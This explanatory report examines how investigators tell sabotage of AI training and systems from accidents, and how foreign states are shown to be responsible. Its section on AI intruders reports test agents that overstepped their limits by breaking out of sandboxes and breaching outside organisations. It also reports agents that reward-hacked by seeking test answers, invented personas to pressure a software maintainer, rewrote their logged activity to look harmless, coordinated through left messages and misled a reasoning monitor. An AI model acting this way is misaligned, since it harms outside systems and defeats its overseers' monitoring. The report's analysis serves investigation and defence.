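Software handled nearly all of the interruptions. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and training still ran for more than 90% of the time. A saboteur who crashed such a run once would have done Meta very little harm, and quite possibly nobody would have asked why it stopped.

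*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a newer run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Hardware again accounted for 78% of them. Llama 3's figures work out at 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, so reliability seems to have improved, although the two teams may have counted interruptions differently.

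Larger clusters offset the improvement. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, one should fail about every 26 minutes.

Some failures make training worse without any component reporting a fault. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, recorded 5,948 of these implicit failures and 38,236 explicit ones in three months on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's system detected implicit failures by looking for sudden fivefold jumps in the loss or in the size of the corrections that training makes to the weights. It found about 65 a day, so if an attacker had caused one a week, it would have been among more than 450 others.

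### Chips that return wrong answers

The accident that most resembles subtle sabotage is silent data corruption, in which a chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Meta blamed it for six interruptions during the 54 days, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while Gemini was training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). The usual cause is a hidden defect. A chip can pass the factory's tests and start making mistakes months later, under the heavy load of a training run.

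Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that silent data corruption can look like harmless numerical noise or make the loss rise sharply. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, introduced faults into two small models. Errors in one part of the attention calculation, which determines how strongly each word in a text affects the others, pushed training off course permanently, while errors elsewhere in the same pass often did not.

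An error can also damage a model without showing up in the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports runs in which the loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run. It is therefore weak evidence of an attack if a model performs slightly worse than forecast after training that looked fine.

Defective chips tend to cause repeated errors on the same servers. On the 32,000-GPU run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, though finding each cause took several hours to several days. If similar errors had moved among dozens of healthy servers, a bad chip would have been a poor explanation.

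Bugs account for many of the remaining failures. The same run lost a growing number of storage drives to a single firmware mistake. Errors in the training material can also produce behaviour that looks planted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found one of its training runs had sometimes rewarded AI agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but broke into the original, copied the answer and received the reward. Someone who saw only the finished model might have suspected that it had been deliberately trained to break into systems.

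### Four explanations

A failure that looks unusual has four main possible explanations. Each predicts something different about when the trouble occurs, what it damages and what happens afterwards.

| Explanation | When it happens | What it damages | What investigators should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Under heavy load, in heat or after an update | Whatever depends on the faulty part | The fault returns until someone repairs the part |
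| Insider with a private motive | After a quarrel or a setback, and when that person has access | A rival's project, or one the insider resents | Actions by one account; trouble ends when the person leaves |
| AI system's own conduct | While the system is running | Whatever stands between the system and its task | Very many rapid actions, and transcripts that record them |
| Foreign state | When the state's operators are ready, perhaps near an important milestone | Something the state wants to copy, delay or control | Patient preparation, and tools or servers seen in other operations |

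These explanations can overlap. A state might recruit an employee who already has a grievance, and the grievance would then be a real motive but only part of the explanation. A state might also run its attack through an AI agent, and the victim would see the same rapid actions as if the agent had acted on its own. An accident can also contribute, for example when a failed update leaves a vulnerability that an attacker exploits.

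The table is most useful for deciding what to look for next. For example, an engineer's anger about losing access to computing power fits the second explanation, but it is weak evidence on its own because large companies employ many angry engineers. It becomes stronger evidence if the damaged project is the one that received the computing power instead.

### Working through a suspicious failure

Investigators should copy the logs before they do anything else, because ordinary repairs destroy evidence. Recovery software restarts the job elsewhere, technicians reinstall the broken server, and full disks overwrite their oldest records. Companies also have a strong reason to make these repairs quickly. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, a cluster the size of Llama 3's wastes almost $800,000 each day it is idle.

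The logs should include the fault codes that a GPU's control software writes when something breaks. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, relied mainly on these codes to detect failures. A code that matches the symptoms makes an accident a more likely explanation, but a missing code is only weak evidence of sabotage, since silent data corruption doesn't produce one. Copies of the logs have to be kept where the cluster's own administrators can't alter them, in case an administrator is responsible. Monitoring tools may also be vulnerable. Axios reports that AI agents under test got into OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026 and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security sensors.

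The next step is to repeat the same part of the run from a checkpoint saved before the trouble. Since training rarely gives exactly the same result twice, the engineers on the 32,000-GPU run wrote a single-server version of the training program that uses the same data at each step. Repeated runs should then end in equivalent checkpoints. If they don't, something is wrong with the server.

Investigators then repeat the test on different hardware and compare the results.

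| Original server | Another server | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Fault returns | Fault disappears | A defective part, or altered firmware, in the original server |
| Fault returns | Fault returns | Code, settings or data, or malware on both servers |
| Fault disappears | Fault disappears | A fault that comes and goes, or a cause that someone has removed |

The right server to test isn't always obvious. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes how a failure in one group of machines spreads to others that are waiting for its results, so the first alarm may come from a healthy machine. The paper's team built a tool that looks for the earliest operation to stall. In one case, the cause was a broken network card that the error logs hadn't revealed.

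If the fault recurs when the software runs on a new server, investigators compare the code, settings, data and outside packages with the last approved versions. An unapproved change may be sabotage, but it may also be an engineer's shortcut to meet a deadline or a well-meant repair. Investigators can undo the change and repeat the run to see whether it caused the damage.

It makes sense to compare the timing of the failures with access records only after that, because the comparison puts individual employees under suspicion. Coincidental matches are common. Suppose three faults strike at random times and each employee is at work for eight hours a day. The chance that a particular person was at work for all three is one in 27, so if 100 people have access, nearly four of them will match by luck on average. A record that one account changed a file a minute before each fault would be much stronger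 evidence.

Even a real daily pattern may not be caused by people. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips, and an investigator could easily have mistaken this for an effect of office hours.

Selective damage may point to a motive. If only a company's most promising experiments fail, somebody may be targeting them. But promising experiments also get the most computing power, and a run on 10,000 GPUs should fail about ten times as often as one on 1,000, so investigators should compare failures per GPU-hour. If the promising runs still fail far more often, investigators should check whether those runs share a building, a batch of chips or a piece of software before looking for a culprit.

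Finally, investigators look for signs that someone removed evidence. A hardware fault can wipe a disk, but it rarely deletes one account's log entries and leaves other accounts' entries intact. Targeted deletion is good evidence that someone had something to hide, but that person could be an employee who broke the run by mistake and panicked.

### Sabotage designed to look like a fault

All these tests depend on sabotage looking different from malfunction, and some states have worked hard to make the two look the same. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. CSO Online's *Researchers unearth industrial sabotage malware that predated Stuxnet by 5 years* (2026) recounts that its makers designed it to cripple Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium while showing their operators recordings of normal readings.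 The operators could see machines breaking, but nothing on their instruments pointed to an attack. Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

The malware fast16 is closer to the problem of AI training because it targeted calculations. In *fast16*, published in 2026, the American security company SentinelOne dates the malware's core components to 2005. The malware looks for particular programs that do high-precision calculations and alters them in memory, which changes their results. It also spreads, so that computers throughout a facility make the same errors.

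This would defeat two of the steps above. The program file on the disk could still match the approved version, because the malware changes the copy in memory. And an engineer who repeated the calculation on a nearby computer would get the same wrong answer and probably trust it. To catch such an attack, investigators need a computer set up from clean copies and never connected to the suspect network. Running a problem whose correct answer they already know also helps.

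Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers the malware almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and describes its use against Iran. According to The Hacker News, a further analysis in May found that it tampered with simulations of nuclear weapons. The Chinese security company Antiy, in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, treats the report by the American company SentinelOne as a display of power. SentinelOne's motive for publishing doesn't change what the code does. It is much harder to establish whose calculations the malware actually spoiled than to establish what the code does.

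Like those simulations, a frontier training run is a long, expensive calculation whose correct result nobody knows in advance. SentinelOne describes fast16 as a forerunner of attacks on costly computing of national importance. But AI training uses fairly imprecise arithmetic and tolerates much noise, so tiny errors that would ruin a physics simulation might not affect a model. An attacker would need errors that were larger or that all pushed in the same direction, and these would be easier to find.

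Attackers have also begun to fake malfunctions to mislead AI systems that investigate attacks. The Hacker News describes malware called Gaslight, which researchers link with high confidence to hackers aligned with North Korea. It contains fake system-failure messages meant to make an AI system examining it doubt its own session. A company that uses AI to sort its alerts should therefore check important error messages against a second source that the intruder couldn't have reached.

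### How far should a finding move a suspicion?

Bayes' rule combines how rare sabotage is with how strongly the evidence points to it. Investigators start with the prior odds, which are the odds of sabotage before they consider the evidence. For each finding, they then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the finding is if sabotage occurred than if the cause was innocent.

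Suppose one in 1,000 serious, unexplained failures is sabotage, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Investigators then discover that someone changed the training settings without approval just before the failure. They judge that such a change is 50 times more likely if the failure was sabotage than if it wasn't. This raises the odds to 50 to 999, or a probability of about 5%, so an internal failure is still about 20 times more likely than sabotage.

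They then find that the logs for the same hour are missing. Suppose logs go missing in 60% of sabotage cases and only 3% of innocent ones, a ratio of 20. If the two findings are independent, the odds of sabotage become 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50%.

But the unapproved change and the missing logs may well have a common cause. An engineer making a hurried repair could have skipped the approval process and wiped the logs by reinstalling the server. Logs might then be missing in 30% of innocent failures that involve an unapproved change, instead of 3%. Missing logs would be only twice as likely under sabotage as in those failures, and the probability of sabotage would rise from 5% to about 9%.

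| Evidence | Odds of sabotage | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Unapproved change (× 50) | 50 to 999 | 5% |
| Missing logs as well, if independent (× 20) | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| Missing logs as well, if a hurried repair often explains both (× 2) | 100 to 999 | 9% |

Investigators can often find out whether one repair explains both findings by asking the engineers on duty or checking for a repair ticket.

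All the numbers here are invented, and the prior odds are the hardest to estimate. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the same two independent findings would give a probability of 91%, and with odds of 1 to 9,999 they would give 9%. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run, so investigators can't take the right figure from past cases. They can check whether their conclusion holds when the prior odds change tenfold. If it doesn't, they need better evidence more than a better estimate of the prior.

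Attacks like fast16 also make the calculation less informative. If an attacker imitates a failing chip well enough, the symptoms are about equally likely under sabotage and accident, so their likelihood ratio is close to one and they hardly change the odds. Finding an actual defect in the chip is stronger evidence of an accident, because a defect is hard to fake.

Knowing that sabotage is likely also does little to identify the saboteur. Suppose investigators put the probability of sabotage at 50%, and believe that four in five saboteurs are insiders with private motives and the rest work for foreign states. Unless the evidence favours one kind of saboteur, the chance that a foreign state is behind the failure is 10%.

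### ByteDance's intern

The best-known allegation of AI training sabotage comes from the Chinese company ByteDance. According to TechNode (2024), it accuses a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research team's model training because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that suing an intern is unusual, especially for so much.

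Posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million and described the intern attending meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless", Fortune (2024) reports. Nobody has confirmed these details. ByteDance maintains that its official projects and other business were unaffected.

If ByteDance's account is right, this was sabotage with a personal motive. The damage affected the team the intern allegedly had a dispute with, during the months when he had access. An agent of a foreign state would probably have looked for a more valuable target than a research project in a commercial technology team. If the same thing had happened at an American company and the intern had been Chinese, many people would have suspected Beijing first, though nothing in the technical evidence would have justified that suspicion.

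The social media story, true or not, also shows why sabotage can be hard to investigate. When a training run fails, the company asks the people who understand it best to explain why, and one of them may have caused the failure.

### xAI's unauthorised change

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI traced the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, the instructions it receives with every question. The company said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

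The change to Grok's prompt was much easier to diagnose than a damaged training run, because engineers can compare two versions of a prompt as easily as two versions of code. The change also told Grok to give a particular answer on one political topic, which a failing chip doesn't do.

The comparison shows that someone wrote the instruction, but not who or why. xAI said the person bypassed its usual review of prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). Cheddar noted that the company didn't name anyone. The early hour is weak evidence, because the person could have been an engineer working late or someone in Europe or Africa, where it was the middle of the day.

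An insider most likely changed the prompt. The change required access, and xAI responded by promising measures to stop its employees from making such changes without review. It had blamed an employee for another unapproved prompt change that February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An outsider could also have used a stolen password, and xAI has not published the access records that would rule this out.

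Outsiders had few means of checking xAI's claim that the change was unauthorised. Someone deleted many of the offending replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In July, after Grok had made antisemitic comments, members of Congress asked xAI whether it had followed a different process for the May update and what had become of the checks it promised (Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). The claim may be true, but there is reason to want the records, because calling a change "unauthorised" lets a company shift the blame for an embarrassing failure to one person.

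### When the intruder is an AI system under test

Since 2026, investigators can no longer reasonably assume that a person carried out a deliberate break-in. That July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the agent took many thousands of actions, stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement but didn't know which model was involved or who was running it.

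Most of this evidence was consistent with a capable foreign intelligence service, but one detail fitted less well. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. This made a criminal less likely, though a state might well want such data.

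On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with the usual safeguards off, and the models had broken out of the test environment to look for the test answers. This explained the interest in cybersecurity datasets. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

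Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but couldn't have identified who was responsible from those records alone. OpenAI had the decisive evidence in the transcripts and schedule of a test. About ten days passed between the intrusion and the explanation.

OpenAI had seen signs earlier. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff correctly traced to AI agents, but they let the test continue. They underestimated how serious the problem was. Axios also describes a second model that gained administrator access on 19 July, in a separate test, by using something that earlier agents had left behind. The two events were therefore connected, much like the missing logs and the unapproved change in the example above, but someone watching the alerts could have mistaken the second for independent confirmation of an outside attack.

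Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

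At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because Claude kept calling the outside world a simulation in its written reasoning. It changed its mind in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three in more depth. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing their task.

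The company reached this view partly by replaying the incidents, as an engineer might replay a training run. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did. Clearer evidence that the target was real did little to stop Claude Mythos 5's attack, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation, the weaker evidence should have had more effect.

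An AI system's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it acted, and can also mislead other AI systems. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the argument that nothing was real. The revised diagnosis is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

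The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a similar incident in progress. On 28 July, its security staff saw data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

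To the maintainer, this would have looked like a human operation. In 2024, somebody used similar pressure to plant a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. Many researchers suspected a state, though nobody has publicly identified the culprit. The AISI agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people challenged it, and left messages that later agents used. Anthropic found no concealment or coordination in its four incidents, but because AI systems sometimes conceal their activity and coordinate, neither behavior is a reliable sign of a human.

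In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project. Anthropic has also tested newer models in a simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test is therefore limited evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

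Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents had different causes: OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic's were connected by mistake and AISI allowed internet access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Monitoring also makes the diagnosis much easier. If suspicious activity starts and stops with a particular test, and the transcripts contain the same actions, an AI system is almost certainly the direct cause. Investigators would still have to check the transcripts for outside instructions, in case somebody had hijacked the agent.

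### The November 2026 outages

In mid-November 2026, several American computer systems failed within days of one another. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) lists Microsoft's email, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines among them. On 13 November, a failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departures since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

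Many people suspected that a cyberattack had caused the string of tech outages. The White House said it had no evidence of one, and President Trump said everything was fine, but senators wanted a fuller explanation (The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026)). WJCT News' *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) also reported no evidence that the outages were connected or coordinated.

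Clusters of outages are less surprising than they feel. Suppose an average week brings one outage big enough to make national news, and the outages are independent. The chance of four or more in a given week is about 2%, so such a week should happen about once a year. People would remember that week and forget the quiet ones.

The outages may also have had a shared cause other than an attack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that officials later blamed a push to fix security vulnerabilities. AI has been finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations that install many fixes in a hurry will sometimes break things. This would make uncoordinated failures at unrelated companies in the same week more likely.

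Officials have an interest in calming the public, and "no evidence" is reassuring only if the search was thorough. Still, each organisation can test their explanation. If hurried repairs were to blame, its records should show an update shortly before the failure, and undoing the update should restore the system. If several organisations instead found the same unapproved change, an attack would be a much better explanation than bad luck.

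## How is a foreign state shown to be responsible?

Attributing interference to a state is a separate step from proving intent, because evidence that identifies a culprit may not show who that person was working for. For example, camera footage can show who put a recorder behind a television without showing who was meant to listen to the recordings.

### Three layers of evidence

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, then at King's College London, described attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty on technical, operational and strategic layers. They rejected the common view that attribution is a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve.

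On the technical side, investigators study how the attack worked, including the intruders' tools, the servers they came through, the language settings on their computers and the hours they kept. In 2013, the American security company Mandiant published a study of a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant had watched the group connect to its attack servers 1,905 times, 97% of the time using Shanghai IP addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. It concluded that the hackers belonged to a Chinese army unit based in Shanghai. China denied this.

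Each of these traces is weak evidence on its own. Anyone can rent a server in Shanghai or change a language setting, and someone who keeps Beijing office hours could be in Singapore, Manila or Perth. It is much harder to fake such traces consistently through years of intrusions.

On the operational layer, analysts ask what kind of organisation could have run the attack. They consider how long it took to prepare, what it cost, what the attackers already knew about the target and what they ignored. An intruder who ignores customers' card details and looks for training code is probably not an ordinary criminal, but a rival company might want the code as much as a government would.

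The strategic layer concerns who wanted the attack and why. A government's motive is useful evidence, but several governments may have the same one. Intercepted communications and human sources can provide far more direct evidence. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Netherlands' intelligence service broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, along with a security camera in the group's building. This reportedly let the service watch attacks in progress and compare the faces of people arriving for work with those of known Russian officers.

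Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of attribution depends on the time and skill available, and that governments devote more of both when the political stakes are higher. A developer that has some research notes stolen may therefore get a much less certain answer about who was responsible than one that has a frontier model stolen.

### Benefit, tolerance, help and direction

Reports of "state-linked" hackers can refer to very different relationships with a government.

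| Relationship | What the state does | Evidence that would show it | Does Article 8 make the act the state's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Gains from the act, perhaps without knowing of it | State use of the stolen technology | No |
| Tolerance | Knows of the act and lets it continue | Warnings that officials received and ignored | No, though the state may have broken a separate duty |
| Help | Provides money, equipment or protection | Payments or shared servers | Not by itself |
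| Direction | Orders the act or controls how people carry it out | Instructions, target lists, reports back to officials | Yes |

International courts often rely on the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, although they aren't a treaty. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as a state's if that person is "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying it out. Soldiers and intelligence officers are covered by other articles, which make a state responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders.

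The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

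Government funding for an AI company would not make each of the company's fake accounts an act of the state. In September, American agencies judged that Chinese distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". At most, they were alleging that the government tolerated the campaigns.

Hackers for hire can move between these categories from one job to the next. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, alleging that the company sometimes hacked at the request of China's security ministries and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it found. The government would have directed the first kind of job but been only a possible customer for the second. Both kinds could use the same malware and servers, so only contracts, messages or witnesses could show which kind a job was. China denies sponsoring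 such hacking.

### Proof in court and confidence in intelligence

To convict someone in an American court, prosecutors must prove every element of the charge beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence the defence can challenge. The charge determines whether they must prove anything about a foreign state.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove about a foreign state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting communications | Nothing | Abdulrahman Alfozan, awaiting trial |
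| Stealing trade secrets | Nothing | Linwei Ding, convicted |
| Economic espionage | The thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent | Linwei Ding, conviction overturned |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | The person agreed to work under a foreign government's direction or control | Ahmad Abouammo, convicted |

The Google case shows how hard it can be to meet even the test of benefit. After the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the jury's espionage verdict for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The theft verdict stands. Ding's application to the Shanghai-backed talent programme was not enough to prove that knowledge or intent, and proving that Beijing had directed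 him would have required much more evidence.

Intelligence agencies can use secret sources, hearsay and a group's past behaviour, and they can report a conclusion that is only probably true. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. If the September advisory used "likely" in this sense, it implies a 20% to 45% chance that Beijing was unaware of the distillation campaigns.

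Confidence is separate from probability and reflects the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts might consider Chinese involvement likely but have low confidence in that view because it depends on one informant. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

Intelligence agencies can be wrong even when they express high confidence in a judgment. In October 2002, American agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors found no active programmes after the invasion.

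Courts don't define proof beyond reasonable doubt as a percentage, but a 70% chance of guilt clearly falls short of it. An agency could therefore be right to warn a developer about a foreign operation that prosecutors could not prove in court.

### What the OpenAI case shows about Saudi Arabia

In the OpenAI recording case, no court filing described in press coverage alleges that Saudi Arabia directed the recording. The criminal complaint does not explain what the defendant, Alfozan, intended to do with the recordings (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). In October, prosecutors told the court that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, aid a foreign government or both, Al-Monitor reports. They also called the case a national security concern. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

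The alleged contact with a member of the royal family could support either motive. Al-Monitor reports that the royal tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He was also a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CNBC. An engineer with such connections might collect a rival's secrets on his own initiative, to advance his career at home.

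The travel arrangements are harder to explain as ordinary business. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If so, the official helped the family leave. He may have done this to bring an agent home, but the tickets may also have been a perk for a sought-after recruit or help for a citizen in trouble. Messages showing why the official paid and when he first heard of the recorder would help distinguish these explanations.

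The consulate's offer to pay bail came after the arrest. A state can become responsible for an act afterwards, but only if it adopts the act as its own. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Offering to pay a citizen's bail does not amount to adopting what the citizen did.

The public evidence therefore points to a relationship with Saudi officials and a possible benefit for Saudi Arabia if the recordings had reached it. It does not show that any official knew about, paid for or asked for the recorder. The Jerusalem Post reports that Judge Alex Tse dismissed the idea of a "spy story" at the bail hearing and added that "the government doesn't have that."

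Some public statements suggest greater Saudi state involvement. The Reuters headline *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) could lead readers to think Riyadh supported the recording, but prosecutors made those allegations in arguing that the suspect was a flight risk. Tucker quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, describing an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications, which identifies the suspect's nationality but not an employer.

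The Twitter case is an example of stronger evidence. A close associate of the crown prince gave Abouammo a watch and paid him, according to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026). In return, Abouammo allegedly provided information about Saudi dissidents, whom the kingdom had an obvious reason to monitor.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had chosen the wrong venue to try Ahmad Abouammo for allegedly sending the FBI false documents (Law360's *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner v. United States*). The ruling did not weaken the evidence of his Saudi connections.

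Comparable evidence against Alfozan might include an official's request for recordings of particular meetings, or a payment soon after he delivered one. Prosecutors told the court in October that more serious charges were possible, and the Twitter charges came about four years after the events. Prosecutors could also charge him with stealing trade secrets without proving any Saudi role. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to prosecutors, many of the OpenAI recordings they found involve possible trade secrets. OpenAI told reporters in October that it had seen no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

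### The December 2026 breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several government networks. *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) lists three targets: a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse publicly available information, the FBI's national crime database, and networks at the Department of Agriculture.

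The officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the system used by the CIA, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They were more cautious about the FBI database, where they thought it likely that the intruders had used Artex. "Quite confident" isn't one of the directive's terms, so readers can't tell whether it means a 70% or 95% probability, or what evidence supports it.

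Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate response from the White House or the FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper's headline called the CIA and FBI systems classified, but Inquisitr and Faisal describe the CIA system as unclassified. Faisal adds that it remains unclear how far the intrusions went and what the hackers took. The Chinese embassy rejected the allegations, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform*.

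The use of Artex is weak evidence of who was responsible. Faisal reports that a Chinese engineer released the tool in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their own defences, and that others later adapted it for attacks. It is open source, so anyone can use it. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow who says that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to adopt new tools. That general habit makes Chinese involvement more plausible, but it doesn't connect anyone to these breaches.

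American officials may have better evidence that they haven't released, such as intercepted messages or the use of servers that Chinese groups had used before. Even if they are right about the hackers, "China-linked" could mean an army officer, a contractor with a government order or a freelancer hoping to sell the data. The public reports support a serious suspicion, held by people with access to secret information, that Chinese hackers were involved, but they don't establish that Beijing ordered the breaches.

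### Planting evidence against someone else

An attacker can also plant clues that point to another country, which is called a false flag. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and the official website during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Security researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, different companies had found similarities to North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware.

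The most striking clue pointed to North Korea. The software that turns source code into a finished program can leave a hidden record of the tools used. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then compared the record with the rest of the program and found that the tools it listed were too old to have produced that code. They concluded that someone had copied the record from the Lazarus malware.

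Other analysts studied the infrastructure. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the American company FireEye, traced documents connected with the attack to a web domain that hackers had used against American election officials in 2016. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks. Russia also had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under its flag after a doping scandal. Russia denies responsibility, and the charges have not come to trial.

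Faking one clue was easy, but to mislead investigators for long, the attackers would have had to fake the tools, the infrastructure and the motive consistently. The case is encouraging for defenders, though it comes from a biased sample. Researchers can study only the false flags that failed, because a successful one would be recorded as an attack by somebody else.

China has accused the United States of similar deception. In 2024, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese government. The centre cited Marble, a CIA tool for disguising malware that was exposed in a 2017 leak. Marble's files contain text in Chinese, Russian and other languages. The leak suggests that the CIA could have planted misleading clues, but it doesn't show that the agency did so in the Volt Typhoon intrusions,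 for which the United States and its allies have published technical evidence.

### Do AI and shared tools make attribution harder?

AI removes some of the traces that investigators have used. An AI agent can work all night and through national holidays, write messages without a non-native speaker's mistakes, and produce code in a style that thousands of other users share. It could also imitate another group's habits, which would make false flags easier.

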